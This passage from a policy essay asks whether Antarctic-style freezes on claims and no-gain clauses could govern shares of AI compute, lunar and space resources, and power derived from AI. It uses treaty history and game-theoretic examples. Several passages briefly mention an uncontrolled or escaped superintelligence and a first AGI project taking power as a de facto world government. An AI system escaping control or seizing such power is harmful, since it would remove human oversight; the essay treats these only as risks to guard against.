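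To keep the temporary terms from becoming permanent, the American delegation announced that if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement within five years, the United States could have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences they had signed the same day. A smaller AI bloc would want to be able to make a similar threat, because otherwise the larger one could let the talks drag on.

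This precedent is encouraging but easy to overstate. The US Senate probably did more than Article VII to bring about equal ceilings, since senators who disliked the higher Soviet numbers had insisted on rough equality in future. According to a document in the Reagan Library, the Vladivostok deal met the demands of Congress and the Defense Department for equal totals. The resulting treaty never took full legal effect. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on a nuclear history website, reports that the United States did not ratify it, though both sides said they would keep to its limits, a promise Washington abandoned in 1986.

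The United States could also accept having fewer launchers. It had more long-range bombers and bases close to the Soviet Union, and a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from another hundred missiles. Extra compute may remain valuable for much longer. If the forecasts of an intelligence explosion are right, five years at 30 units against 70 could leave the smaller bloc too weak to insist on anything when talks resumed, whatever the treaty's terms on precedent. The comparison with 1972 is much closer if those forecasts are wrong and AI progresses more steadily.

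The larger bloc would also have to want the deal. It would keep its 70 units in use and its rival would stop catching up, which would matter a lot to a bloc that fears being overtaken. A bloc that expects to pull further ahead, as the United States might given Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, would have less reason to accept any cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, and think only fear of superintelligence could persuade governments to sign.

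A no-gain clause would fit in Article VI of the draft, which allows the executive council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year while leaving room to replace old ones and expand a little. The article has no rule for dividing the permitted chips among countries. A clause stating that no year's allocation sets a precedent might persuade a country with few chips to accept a small allocation until the review conference, which meets every three years. But only the United States and China, as the council's first members, could change the terms then.

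## Could claims to resources in space be held open?

The Moon and the asteroids have much more in common with the Antarctica of 1959 than data centres do. Nobody lives on them, few countries can reach them, and no government owns any part of them. *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?* (Padden, 2022) reports that as early as 1962 a United Nations legal committee turned to the Antarctic Treaty as an "excellent precedent" for space. *From Ice to Ether* (Raclin, 1986) points out that the International Geophysical Year, which brought many research stations to Antarctica, also produced the first satellites.

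The comparison with Antarctica depends on space resources being worth very little today. If AI made them valuable within a few years, a freeze on claims would have to hold with far more at stake than Guyana's oil.

### How an empty place could become valuable

In their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow it. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. Once AI and dexterous robots can do nearly all skilled work, factories can build more factories, power plants and robots without needing more human workers.

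The paper gives two rough estimates of the pace. The first assumes that automated factories can double their number in two years and that three-quarters of them work on doing so, in which case the total doubles about every two and a half years. The second is based on prices. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in under six months. If its owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double in about the same time. Both estimates assume robots far more capable than those of 2025, when the paper appeared.

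Growth on Earth would reach a limit much sooner than growth in space. People use about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the planet receives from sunlight, and solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could raise energy use a hundredfold. Collectors in space that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work would raise energy use more than a billionfold.

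The timing depends heavily on the doubling time, as some simple arithmetic shows.

| Doubling time | Hundredfold growth takes | Billionfold growth takes | Size of a country with a one-year head start, compared with its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 75 years | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 7 years | 30 years | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3 years | 15 years | 4 times |

If two countries' space industries double in size every six months and one starts a year earlier, the earlier one stays four times as large as the other. It will have taken 80 per cent of whatever they are competing for by the time it runs out. If the industries double every two and a half years instead, the same head start gives the earlier one about 57 per cent.

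A country could also pull far ahead without leaving Earth, which has room for six or seven doublings first. The contest might then be over before anyone mined an asteroid, and rules for space would matter much less. Forecasts about space industry also have a poor record. Raclin reports that in 1986 an American national commission called for pilot mining plants on the Moon by 2007, and there are still none.

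### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of any part of space, the Moon included, whether a state declares itself sovereign there, uses or occupies the place, or tries some other way. The treaty prohibits claims rather than freezing them, since no government had a claim to preserve. The ban on appropriation by use or occupation has much of the same effect as the Antarctic no-gain rule, because a state cannot gain title to part of the Moon by building a base there.

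The prohibition is weaker than the freeze in one respect, because no old claims would revive if it ended. A state therefore has less to fear from leaving the Outer Space Treaty, which it can do on one year's notice.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has held up well against overt national claims. In 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the stretches of orbit above them where satellites stay over one spot, but hardly any other country accepted the claims. The treaty is much less clear about whether a company may keep what it digs up. The American government reads Article II as covering resources only while they are still in the ground. Officials from other countries, including Russia, have objected to this reading.

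Governments tried to postpone the question in the 1979 Moon Agreement. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promise to set up rules for exploiting them when that is about to become feasible. In the meantime, placing people or equipment on the Moon creates no ownership of the surface, which is close to what Chile proposed for Antarctica in 1948. But the agreement has fewer than twenty parties, and none of the biggest space powers joined, according to *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. American opponents feared that, with the rules still unwritten, the agreement would amount to a moratorium. The countries most likely to mine had the least to gain from waiting, as with the seabed moratorium.

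Governments have since made their own rules. A 2015 American law gives citizens and companies property rights in the resources they extract, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, principles for exploring space that the United States launched in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They also let operators announce safety zones, where others should coordinate with the operator before doing anything that might interfere. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) counts seventy signatories but notes that the accords are not binding and create no enforcement body. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar station.

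In 2020 NASA also signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies. It wanted to establish a practice of such sales, which could later support the American reading of Article II. Governments similarly used stamps and whaling licences as evidence for their claims in Antarctica in the 1940s. A no-gain rule would have stopped the soil contracts from counting as legal support for the American reading.

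### An American claim to the best part of the Moon?

On 5 August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said at a press conference that everyone knew which part of the Moon was best, because it had ice and sunlight. "We want to get there first and claim that for America," he said. NASA was planning to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030.

In *Return to the Moon* (January 2026), Nelson and Schuman concluded that Article II rules out such a claim, but that other articles allow much of what a claim would bring. A state keeps jurisdiction over its equipment and crew. It may set up stations and require advance notice from visitors, and other states must consult it before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. A reactor would therefore give its owner practical control of the ground around it. Nobody knows how long that control could last before it counted as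 appropriation. Padden argues that states could make similar exclusive claims on Mars in practice, if not in law.

Nelson and Schuman also note that NASA's directive on the reactor did not adopt Duffy's language. American statements since then have been inconsistent. In early September 2026 President Trump posted a picture of the Moon captioned "The Moon is Ours" (Milovanovic, 2026, *Trump claims the US owns the moon*). Two months later a presidential proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026), called space "the province of all humans" and open to a permanent American presence, consistent with the country's international obligations. Smith (2026) observes in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* that the proclamation provides neither direction nor funding. Scott Pace, a space official in Trump's first term, told Smith that the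 wording fits the 1967 treaty but does not make space a global commons in law.

NASA has promised about $20 billion over seven years for a base at the lunar south pole, and in November it chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of delivery work (Salter, 2026, *How do we settle the final frontier?*). A Chinese lander due next year and an Indo-Japanese rover are also headed for the area, both aiming for about 89° South, and American and European missions are planned within a few degrees of them (Mehta, 2026, *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*).

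The area within one degree of the lunar pole covers roughly 2,900 square kilometres, a little more than Luxembourg. Only some of it has a sunlit ridge near an icy crater, so a lunar station, unlike an Antarctic one, could occupy one of only a handful of good sites.

Data centres in orbit may come sooner than mines. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google announced the same month that it would launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. Its stock-market filing, which Salter quotes, also describes factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar materials. These companies can occupy an orbit without holding title to it, simply by filling it with satellites, and the international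 system for registering the satellites' radio frequencies largely favours whoever files first.

### Ways of putting off the decision

Forethought's essay on improving the future suggests several ways to keep the question open, the simplest of which is to delay large-scale extraction. For environmental reasons, some researchers have called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*.

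A delay in settling claims needs a boundary between small and large uses of resources. A base that melts ice for drinking water should hardly need a treaty, but a thousand self-copying factories probably should. A yearly limit in tonnes for each country would separate the two fairly well, and it would restrict nobody at first because no country is near it. But it would ban use above that amount, and the ban would need policing, as the Antarctic mining ban does.

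Governments could also require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses space resources. This would reverse the American position, under which a company may mine unless something forbids it. The UN's space committee decides by consensus, so if it gave the approvals, a single member could block every mine, much as China and Russia now block marine reserves in the Southern Ocean. Under majority voting, countries without rockets could outvote those that have them, which the United States and China are unlikely to accept. The committee has had a working group on space resources since 2021, but 80,000 Hours calls it slow-moving.

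Governments could also agree now on rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A government that dismisses the forecasts could readily sign such an agreement, since it would not expect the rules to apply. But it would be hard to tell when the rules had taken effect, because there is no accepted test for the start of an intelligence explosion. The company whose AI had started one would have the best evidence and a strong motive to conceal it.

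The 1 per cent trigger is easier to check but may measure the wrong thing. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. Satellite internet could therefore bring the rules into force without any mining. But lunar factories that only built more factories might sell almost nothing and never reach the threshold. The amount of power generated or rock processed off Earth would be a better measure.

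The trigger would also have to come early. The conference that wrote the law of the sea took nine years, while an industry that doubles every six months would grow from 1 per cent of the size of today's world economy to its full size in a little over three years.

The essay's most modest suggestion is that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. A variant would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. One reason to agree, from the 80,000 Hours guide, is that national interests count for little in questions so remote, so a government can show goodwill while giving up almost nothing. 80,000 Hours acknowledges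 that this may not hold in practice.

Claims to resources in space are the closest match to Antarctic claims in 1959, because nobody can reach those resources yet or profit soon from being first. But members would have to enforce the clause before a launch. 80,000 Hours describes small, very fast probes that could copy themselves on arrival and settle much of the reachable universe. Once launched, they might be impossible to recall or overtake, so a single violation could be permanent.

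### A no-gain clause for space

An Article IV for space could be quite short:

> 1. Nothing in this agreement affects any party's position on whether anyone may own resources in space, or on how to share them.
> 2. Nothing a party does or fails to do in space while this agreement is in force shall create, support or defeat a right to a site, an orbit or resources still in place. Nor shall it count for or against any party when the parties settle their shares.
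> 3. Paragraph 2 also covers companies and individuals whose activities in space a party is responsible for.

The United States could sign this without giving up its reading of Article II, and Indonesia could sign while maintaining that space resources are the common heritage of mankind. The clause would also remove one reason to hurry. A country that fears losing the lunar south pole may now want to land even a token craft there early, in case being first counts later. Under paragraph 2, being first would not count. Companies could still have safety zones to protect their equipment, but a zone could never become a right to the site.

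Suppose an American company lands beside a crater that holds ten million tonnes of ice. It claims no title to the crater. It mines 10,000 tonnes in the first year and doubles its output every year after that. The clause doesn't affect its business, because American law lets it own the ice it digs up and it has no use for the crater itself. A Chinese company has an equal right to the remaining ice but must keep clear of the machinery. Diplomats who settled the shares at the end of the ninth year would still have about five million tonnes to divide, but if they waited another year, the company would have mined it all.

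The clause therefore protects every party's right to a crater, even after the ice in it has been mined. A fourth paragraph could provide that whatever a party's companies take counts against its share in the final settlement. If the two countries later agreed on equal halves, and the American company had already taken five million tonnes, the rest would go to China. Mining early would then be legal but less rewarding. This works only if some ice is left and the United States accepts the result. Making companies pay into a common fund as they mine would be safer, and would resemble the way Malaysia and Thailand divide the income from their disputed gas.

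Sunlight needs a different rule, because collecting it this year leaves just as much for next year. The first party to collect it still gains a good position and the energy to build more collectors, and panels close to the Sun can shade those farther out. The parties would have to limit how much collecting area each could put up.

Today the no-gain clause would probably work reasonably well even without these additions. A presence on the Moon costs billions of dollars and yields almost nothing to sell, so it meets the earlier condition that a presence must be worth less than it costs. Cheap robots and a huge demand for energy could make it profitable within a few years. The clause might delay a race for sites until then, but it would need limits on quantities in place before rapid industrial growth began.

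### What waiting would cost, and who might refuse

Delay would mean forgoing major benefits if space is as valuable as its advocates believe. 80,000 Hours expects settlements beyond Earth to make humanity more resilient to disasters on one planet, and to allow growth to continue for centuries longer than it could on Earth. But if there is room for hundredfold growth on Earth first, putting off large-scale extraction in space would sacrifice little for the first three to seventeen years, depending on the doubling time. The stronger objection is that limiting industry in space pushes it back onto Earth, where covering deserts with solar panels could do more harm than mining an asteroid nobody has visited.

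Leaving claims open could also deter investors. Raclin argued in 1986 that companies would not take the risks of mining in space without knowing how the rewards would be divided. A delay is meant to discourage very large projects, but the same uncertainty could stop small ones, from which people would learn a good deal about which rules make sense.

A rival might also cheat. If industry doubled every six months, a country that secretly started a year early would have four times as much of it as one that kept its word. Launches and large industries are hard to hide, but the early stages are easier to disguise. A self-copying mine on an asteroid behind the Sun might pass for research or ordinary prospecting, as Russia's seismic surveys do in Antarctica. 80,000 Hours doubts that governments could agree on a serious delay, because companies want the profits and states fear a rival's dominance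 in space. It puts more hope in deciding early how to allocate property and resolve disputes. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* similarly calls for rules before anyone draws the first perimeter.

There is a good argument for settling shares now, while nobody knows who will be ahead. A country that might end up second has reason to accept a fair division, and it loses that reason once it knows it is first. MacAskill objects that nobody yet knows what a good division would be. One compromise would be to guarantee every country a minimum share now and leave the rest undecided.

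Private companies are the hardest to bind. Salter argues that a purely private settlement on the Moon may escape Article II, because private ownership does not extend any state's sovereignty. The 1967 treaty requires a state to authorise and supervise its companies, but Salter does not regard supervision as jurisdiction. The argument is weak on enforcement, which matters most. An owner needs someone to enforce the title, and if American courts ordered a Chinese company to leave a crater in favour of an American one, China would reasonably see that as the United States governing the crater.

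A company could also register in a country outside the agreement, and some small state would probably offer it good terms. For now, the large space powers could stop the company, because its rockets need launch sites and licences. They would have less control if a factory on the Moon could build and launch its own spacecraft.

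## Could the power that AI confers be set aside until it is settled?

Governments can weaken a claim to a lunar crater by refusing to recognise it, but refusing to recognise a lead in AI would achieve very little, because its holder could still use it. Power derived from AI is nearly all control, which Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty did not freeze.

The power that AI confers is also harder to freeze than a claim to land. Argentina's sector was the same size in 1991 as in 1961, but a lead in AI could widen during negotiations. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. A state that started the talks as one of several strong powers might no longer need an agreement by the end.

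In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider how much power the first project to build AGI might gain, where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If progress after that were fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, the project might raise an army very quickly, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and seize the resources of space. It would then be a de facto world government and would share power only if it chose to. They call this speculative. They also think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government could watch it and take it over.

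Other researchers doubt that any state could gain such an advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the state would have to be able to stop nearly all nuclear retaliation. But they add that a rival's fear of such an advantage could cause a war even if no state could gain one.

### A deal worth signing today and breaking next year

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments fight at all. War is destructive, so there must be some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. One of his answers is that no higher authority can make states keep to such an agreement.

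Suppose a leader and a rival are to share an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, but the war would destroy a fifth of the income. Each would expect 400 from fighting and 500 from an equal split, so both should sign an agreement to split it. A year later, better AI has raised the leader's chance of winning a war to 90 per cent.

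| | Today, with ten years to come | A year later, with nine years to come |
|---|---|---|
| Income still to divide | 1,000 | 900 |
| Leader's chance of winning a war | 50% | 90% |
| What the leader can expect from war | 400 | 648 |
| What an equal split gives the leader | 500 | 450 |

The leader now gains by breaking the deal, and the rival can see this in advance. Once the leader can get 648 by force, nobody will believe its promise to take less, so the rival can count on at most 252 of the remaining 900. Even if the leader handed over the whole first year's income, the rival would end up with at most 352, less than the 400 that fighting today is worth. The rival therefore attacks, or sabotages the leader's data centres, while it still has an even chance of winning, and both sides lose the 500 they could have had.

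In general, according to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), peace breaks down when the increase in what one side could win by force exceeds what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the increase is 248 and the saving is 200. If the leader's chances had risen only to 80 per cent, the increase would have been 176. The rival could then have counted on 424 and would have done better to wait. Large, sudden shifts in power are the dangerous ones, and an intelligence explosion might produce the largest and most sudden on record. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so it could also set factions within one country against each other.

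In Fearon's account, war can start even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. His example is the Balkans before 1914, when Russia was growing stronger and might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not exploit this. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

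Forethought's essay on improving the future is more hopeful, because the United States and China would deal with each other repeatedly. If one built more power stations than it had pledged, the other could respond the following year. Fearon describes two gunslingers who cannot rely on this. Each would like to live in peace but would prefer to shoot the other in the back, and the one who is shot cannot respond. Repeated dealings can therefore support limits on power stations, but not on a technology where a single breach might be decisive.

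This problem barely arose in Antarctica. More territory there would not have helped Britain defeat Argentina, so conceding some did not weaken a country in the next dispute. In 1939, by contrast, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A lead in AI is much more like those islands than like Antarctic territory, because the country that holds it could use it to win further concessions.

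Fearon suggests that a rising state can give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rivals have less reason to attack. It has to do this before the shift in power, while it still has something to fear from them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The best argument for acting early is that nobody yet knows which country will reach superintelligence first. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion suggests that the United States and China could each promise now that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might agree, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

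A guaranteed 20 per cent share and a one-in-five chance of 100 per cent deliver the same amount on average. The guarantee is better only if each additional slice is worth less to a country than the one before. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. The guaranteed share is then worth about 4.5 and the gamble 2, so the country would accept a guarantee of as little as 4 per cent instead of the gamble.

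The assumption is plausible for wealth, because if AI made a country a hundred times richer, its people would probably care much less about the next hundredfold increase. It is less plausible for relative power, because a government that wants above all to be stronger than its rival gains little from a 20 per cent share if the rival gets 80, and might prefer to gamble.

Over-confidence can also prevent a deal. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent and China puts its own at 40 per cent. If each wants a share equal to its chance of winning, their demands add up to 130 per cent. With the square-root values, they would accept 81 and 16 per cent, which leaves 3 per cent to spare. But if China put its chance at 50 per cent, it would want 25 per cent, and no division would satisfy both because the total would be 106 per cent.

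The United States also already has a lead in the race, with models about seven months ahead of China's according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A closer race would make equal terms easier to agree on, but it might also make cheating more tempting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a game-theoretic model, that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because a small sprint can then decide who wins.

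The argument explains why both sides might sign, but Forethought acknowledges that the winner would no longer have any incentive to share. The promise therefore needs an enforcement mechanism that will still work after the shift in power. It is also a partial settlement, since it guarantees each side a minimum share, whereas Article IV did not set any shares.

A country could apply the same reasoning to itself. Nearly all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take over their government. Once it becomes clear which people AI might enable to do so, those people will have a reason to object to the safeguards.

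### A month to write the rules

In January 2026 Forethought published a note by MacAskill, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which he describes as unfinished. It proposes that the United States promise in advance to stop developing frontier AI for one month once an intelligence explosion seems about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, using technical tests, investment figures and economic data. During the month the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI itself, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

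Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not commit aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The delegates would give advice, but the US government would probably still make the decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he considers almost entirely American work.

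The pause is the plan's closest parallel to the Antarctic freeze, because it holds the parties roughly where they are while they talk. The plan lacks Article IV's other protections. A without-prejudice clause could establish that attending does not mean accepting American leadership. A no-gain rule could prevent anything a country builds, learns or steals during the month from improving its share in any later treaty. The United States would give up little by agreeing to these clauses, and they might make it easier for China to attend.

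A month is very little time for the convention. The Washington conference of 1959 took almost seven weeks to agree on one treaty about a nearly uninhabited continent, even after seventeen months of preparatory talks. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand and thinks they could extend the convention. He concedes that the plan would fail if AI went from the threshold to superintelligence within days, or if the leader were only a few months ahead and felt unable to give up a month of that lead.

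A pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, a follower six months behind would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. After two years of pause, it would need less than six because it would have many more chips. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to notice secret work and respond, so both sides must spend more on monitoring.

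In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring for almost 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth signing. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and could be far off. But one plan Gan discusses, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods. If the agreement also capped the growth in chips, it would stay worthwhile for longer.

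### Temporary terms for a joint project

MacAskill has also drafted a treaty under which several governments would build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to do any frontier training outside it. The terms would be temporary, and definitive ones would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that also began on interim terms.

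The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that train no frontier models without permission and attack no member. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI should obey, would need two-thirds of the votes.

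If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent that carried votes, or just over two-thirds. Forethought's outline of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out, so the United States could end up deciding everything.

MacAskill and Hadshar recommend fixing each country's voting weight at the start of such a project, a rule very close to Article IV. They recommend this because AI might later allow populations to grow extremely fast, perhaps by adding digital citizens. If votes followed population, each country would have a reason to increase its population, much as claimants once built more stations, but with fixed weights that growth would bring no extra votes.

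The timetable is the weak point, because members might not agree on definitive terms until five years after AGI, and by then whoever controlled the system might not need the others. MacAskill and Hadshar want to wait because people will understand the choices better by then and will have AI to help them. That is a good reason to delay the decision, but the delay makes the commitment problem worse.

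Forethought's plan tries to deal with this through hardware. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut them down. The project would also split the encrypted model weights among the nine founders, and six would have to agree before anyone could use them. This is Fearon's remedy of giving away some sources of one's strength, and it would do more to bring the United States back to negotiations than a date in a treaty. It works only while nobody has a secret copy of the weights or enough other computers to run them.

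### What a freeze could cover

A legal right depends on other people's cooperation. A company's profits are safe because courts and banks treat them as the company's, but a company that has a method for breaking codes can use it without anyone's recognition. A freeze can therefore work on what AI's owners hold because others recognize it as theirs, but it hardly affects what they can do without that recognition.

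Legal authority is the easiest kind of power to suspend. Suppose a joint AI project took over air traffic control or disease monitoring for thirty countries. The agreement could provide that nothing the project did in its first ten years gave it a right to continue, and that each country had to consent again. Without such a clause, people might come to treat a temporary arrangement as the lawful one because it had lasted so long.

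Governments could also suspend claims to windfall profits by having companies pay everything above a set level into an account that belongs to nobody until the parties agree on shares. Unlike a freeze on claims to chips, this would also limit control, because a company can't build data centres with money it can't spend. Companies could avoid the rule by spending their revenue on data centres first and reporting no profit, so it would have to apply to revenue or count spending on new construction as profit.

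Territory would be simpler to set aside, at least in theory. The parties could agree not to recognise a state's title to any land, seabed or orbital position it gained through its lead in AI, including any that a weaker country ceded under pressure. But refusing recognition would not stop an army from occupying the land, as Argentina's did in the Falklands in 1982.

Emergency powers are a domestic case. A government facing an AI-driven crisis might take control of companies, networks or the police, and a law could make those powers lapse unless the legislature renewed them. But governments can avoid such limits by interpreting them narrowly. An American president who starts a military operation without congressional approval is supposed to end hostilities within 60 days. Patell and Guest note that during the 2011 air strikes on Libya, the administration argued that the operation did not amount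 to "hostilities".

A government can lock up a model, but it can't suspend the knowledge its scientists have already gained from it. Patell and Guest add that even an AI that reliably refused to design weapons could contribute to ordinary research that people later used to build them. A government can promise not to use the results, but the reliability of that promise depends on the government.

The parties could limit military reach by destroying weapons, capping their numbers or changing how they work, but not by leaving it undecided. Patell and Guest discuss a speculative example, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. These measures are all arms control, and a clause on claims would add little to them.

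The least visible of these powers may be a provider's power over those who depend on it. If Kenya's hospitals, tax office and electricity grid all ran on one American company's AI, a treaty could state that this gave neither the company nor the United States any authority over Kenya. But both sides would still know that the company could switch the service off, and Kenya would become more dependent every year the freeze lasted. A second supplier, or a copy of the system on Kenyan computers, would protect Kenya more than any treaty clause.

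Patell and Guest also look for ways to ensure that a powerful state would lose something by breaking its promise. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The size of the deposit is hard to set, because an amount that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The owner might also take the chips back by force. Still, a modest deposit could reassure rivals enough to stop them from starting a war if they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect to catch up in time.

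### Why the leading states might not sign

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks most treaties of this kind are hopeless because the states that matter don't want them. The United States has most of the frontier developers and can regulate them through its own laws, so it needs little from anyone else. It would also distrust anything led by China. Middle-sized countries know less about AI than the two powers they would be trying to restrain, and have little to bargain with. Inspection would mean opening secret models and data centres to a rival.

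Leicht also argues that governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can write treaties. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became a major political issue, more senior politicians took over, reopened compromises officials had already reached, and nearly stopped the law from passing. Politicians could likewise reopen and endanger a treaty on AI-derived power each time a new model caused alarm.

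Some strategists expect rivals to enforce restraint without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. That threat may be weak. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, does not consider it credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that countries would struggle to see how far a rival had got.

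Roussel and colleagues dispute the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. They argue that a state should prefer to pause if it is worried enough that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin the winner as well as the loser. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version with invented odds shows how this works. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe harms both states equally. Two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races against one that pauses wins 80 per cent of the time. A win by a racing state ends in catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice only when the catastrophe is less than 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, racing is the better choice as long as the catastrophe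 is less than 7.5 times as bad. When the catastrophe falls between those two thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it does not.

In that middle range, the outcome could depend on verification. Inspecting data centres is difficult, as the drafts on computing limits show, but here inspectors only have to reassure two governments that both want to pause. Inspection helps less if a short breach would be decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements that rely on verification alone would then become unstable, because a state could discover the cheating too late to respond. Devices that physically prevent a chip from doing forbidden work might solve this, but Patell and Guest report that the technology could take several years to develop.

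It is harder to tell whether leaders are afraid enough. Roussel and colleagues cite a growing number of expert warnings, and polls in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it is safe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and ran one of those polls. American opinion is also weak evidence of what China's leaders fear. According to the IAPS analysis, Beijing might share the concern because an American system that escaped control would be no better for China than American domination.

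On American incentives, MacAskill replies that even a leader has to worry about rivals. By agreeing to the convention, the United States would reduce the risk that others steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment or components that advanced chips depend on, so they have more bargaining power than Leicht allows, provided they act together and before the leader can do without them. The United States would also give up less by promising early, since it does not yet have the advantage and may never get it.

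Leicht would rather prepare for a crisis, with short, narrow texts that leaders could adopt quickly when an AI disaster suddenly aligns their interests. The Washington Naval Treaty came about in a similar way, after Britain could no longer afford the battleship race. But with AI-derived power, the crisis that persuades everyone to agree might be the one that gives a single state a lead the others can't close. A without-prejudice clause and a no-gain rule would at least fit on one page, and governments could have them ready. The United States took up Escudero's plan for Antarctica ten years after he proposed it.
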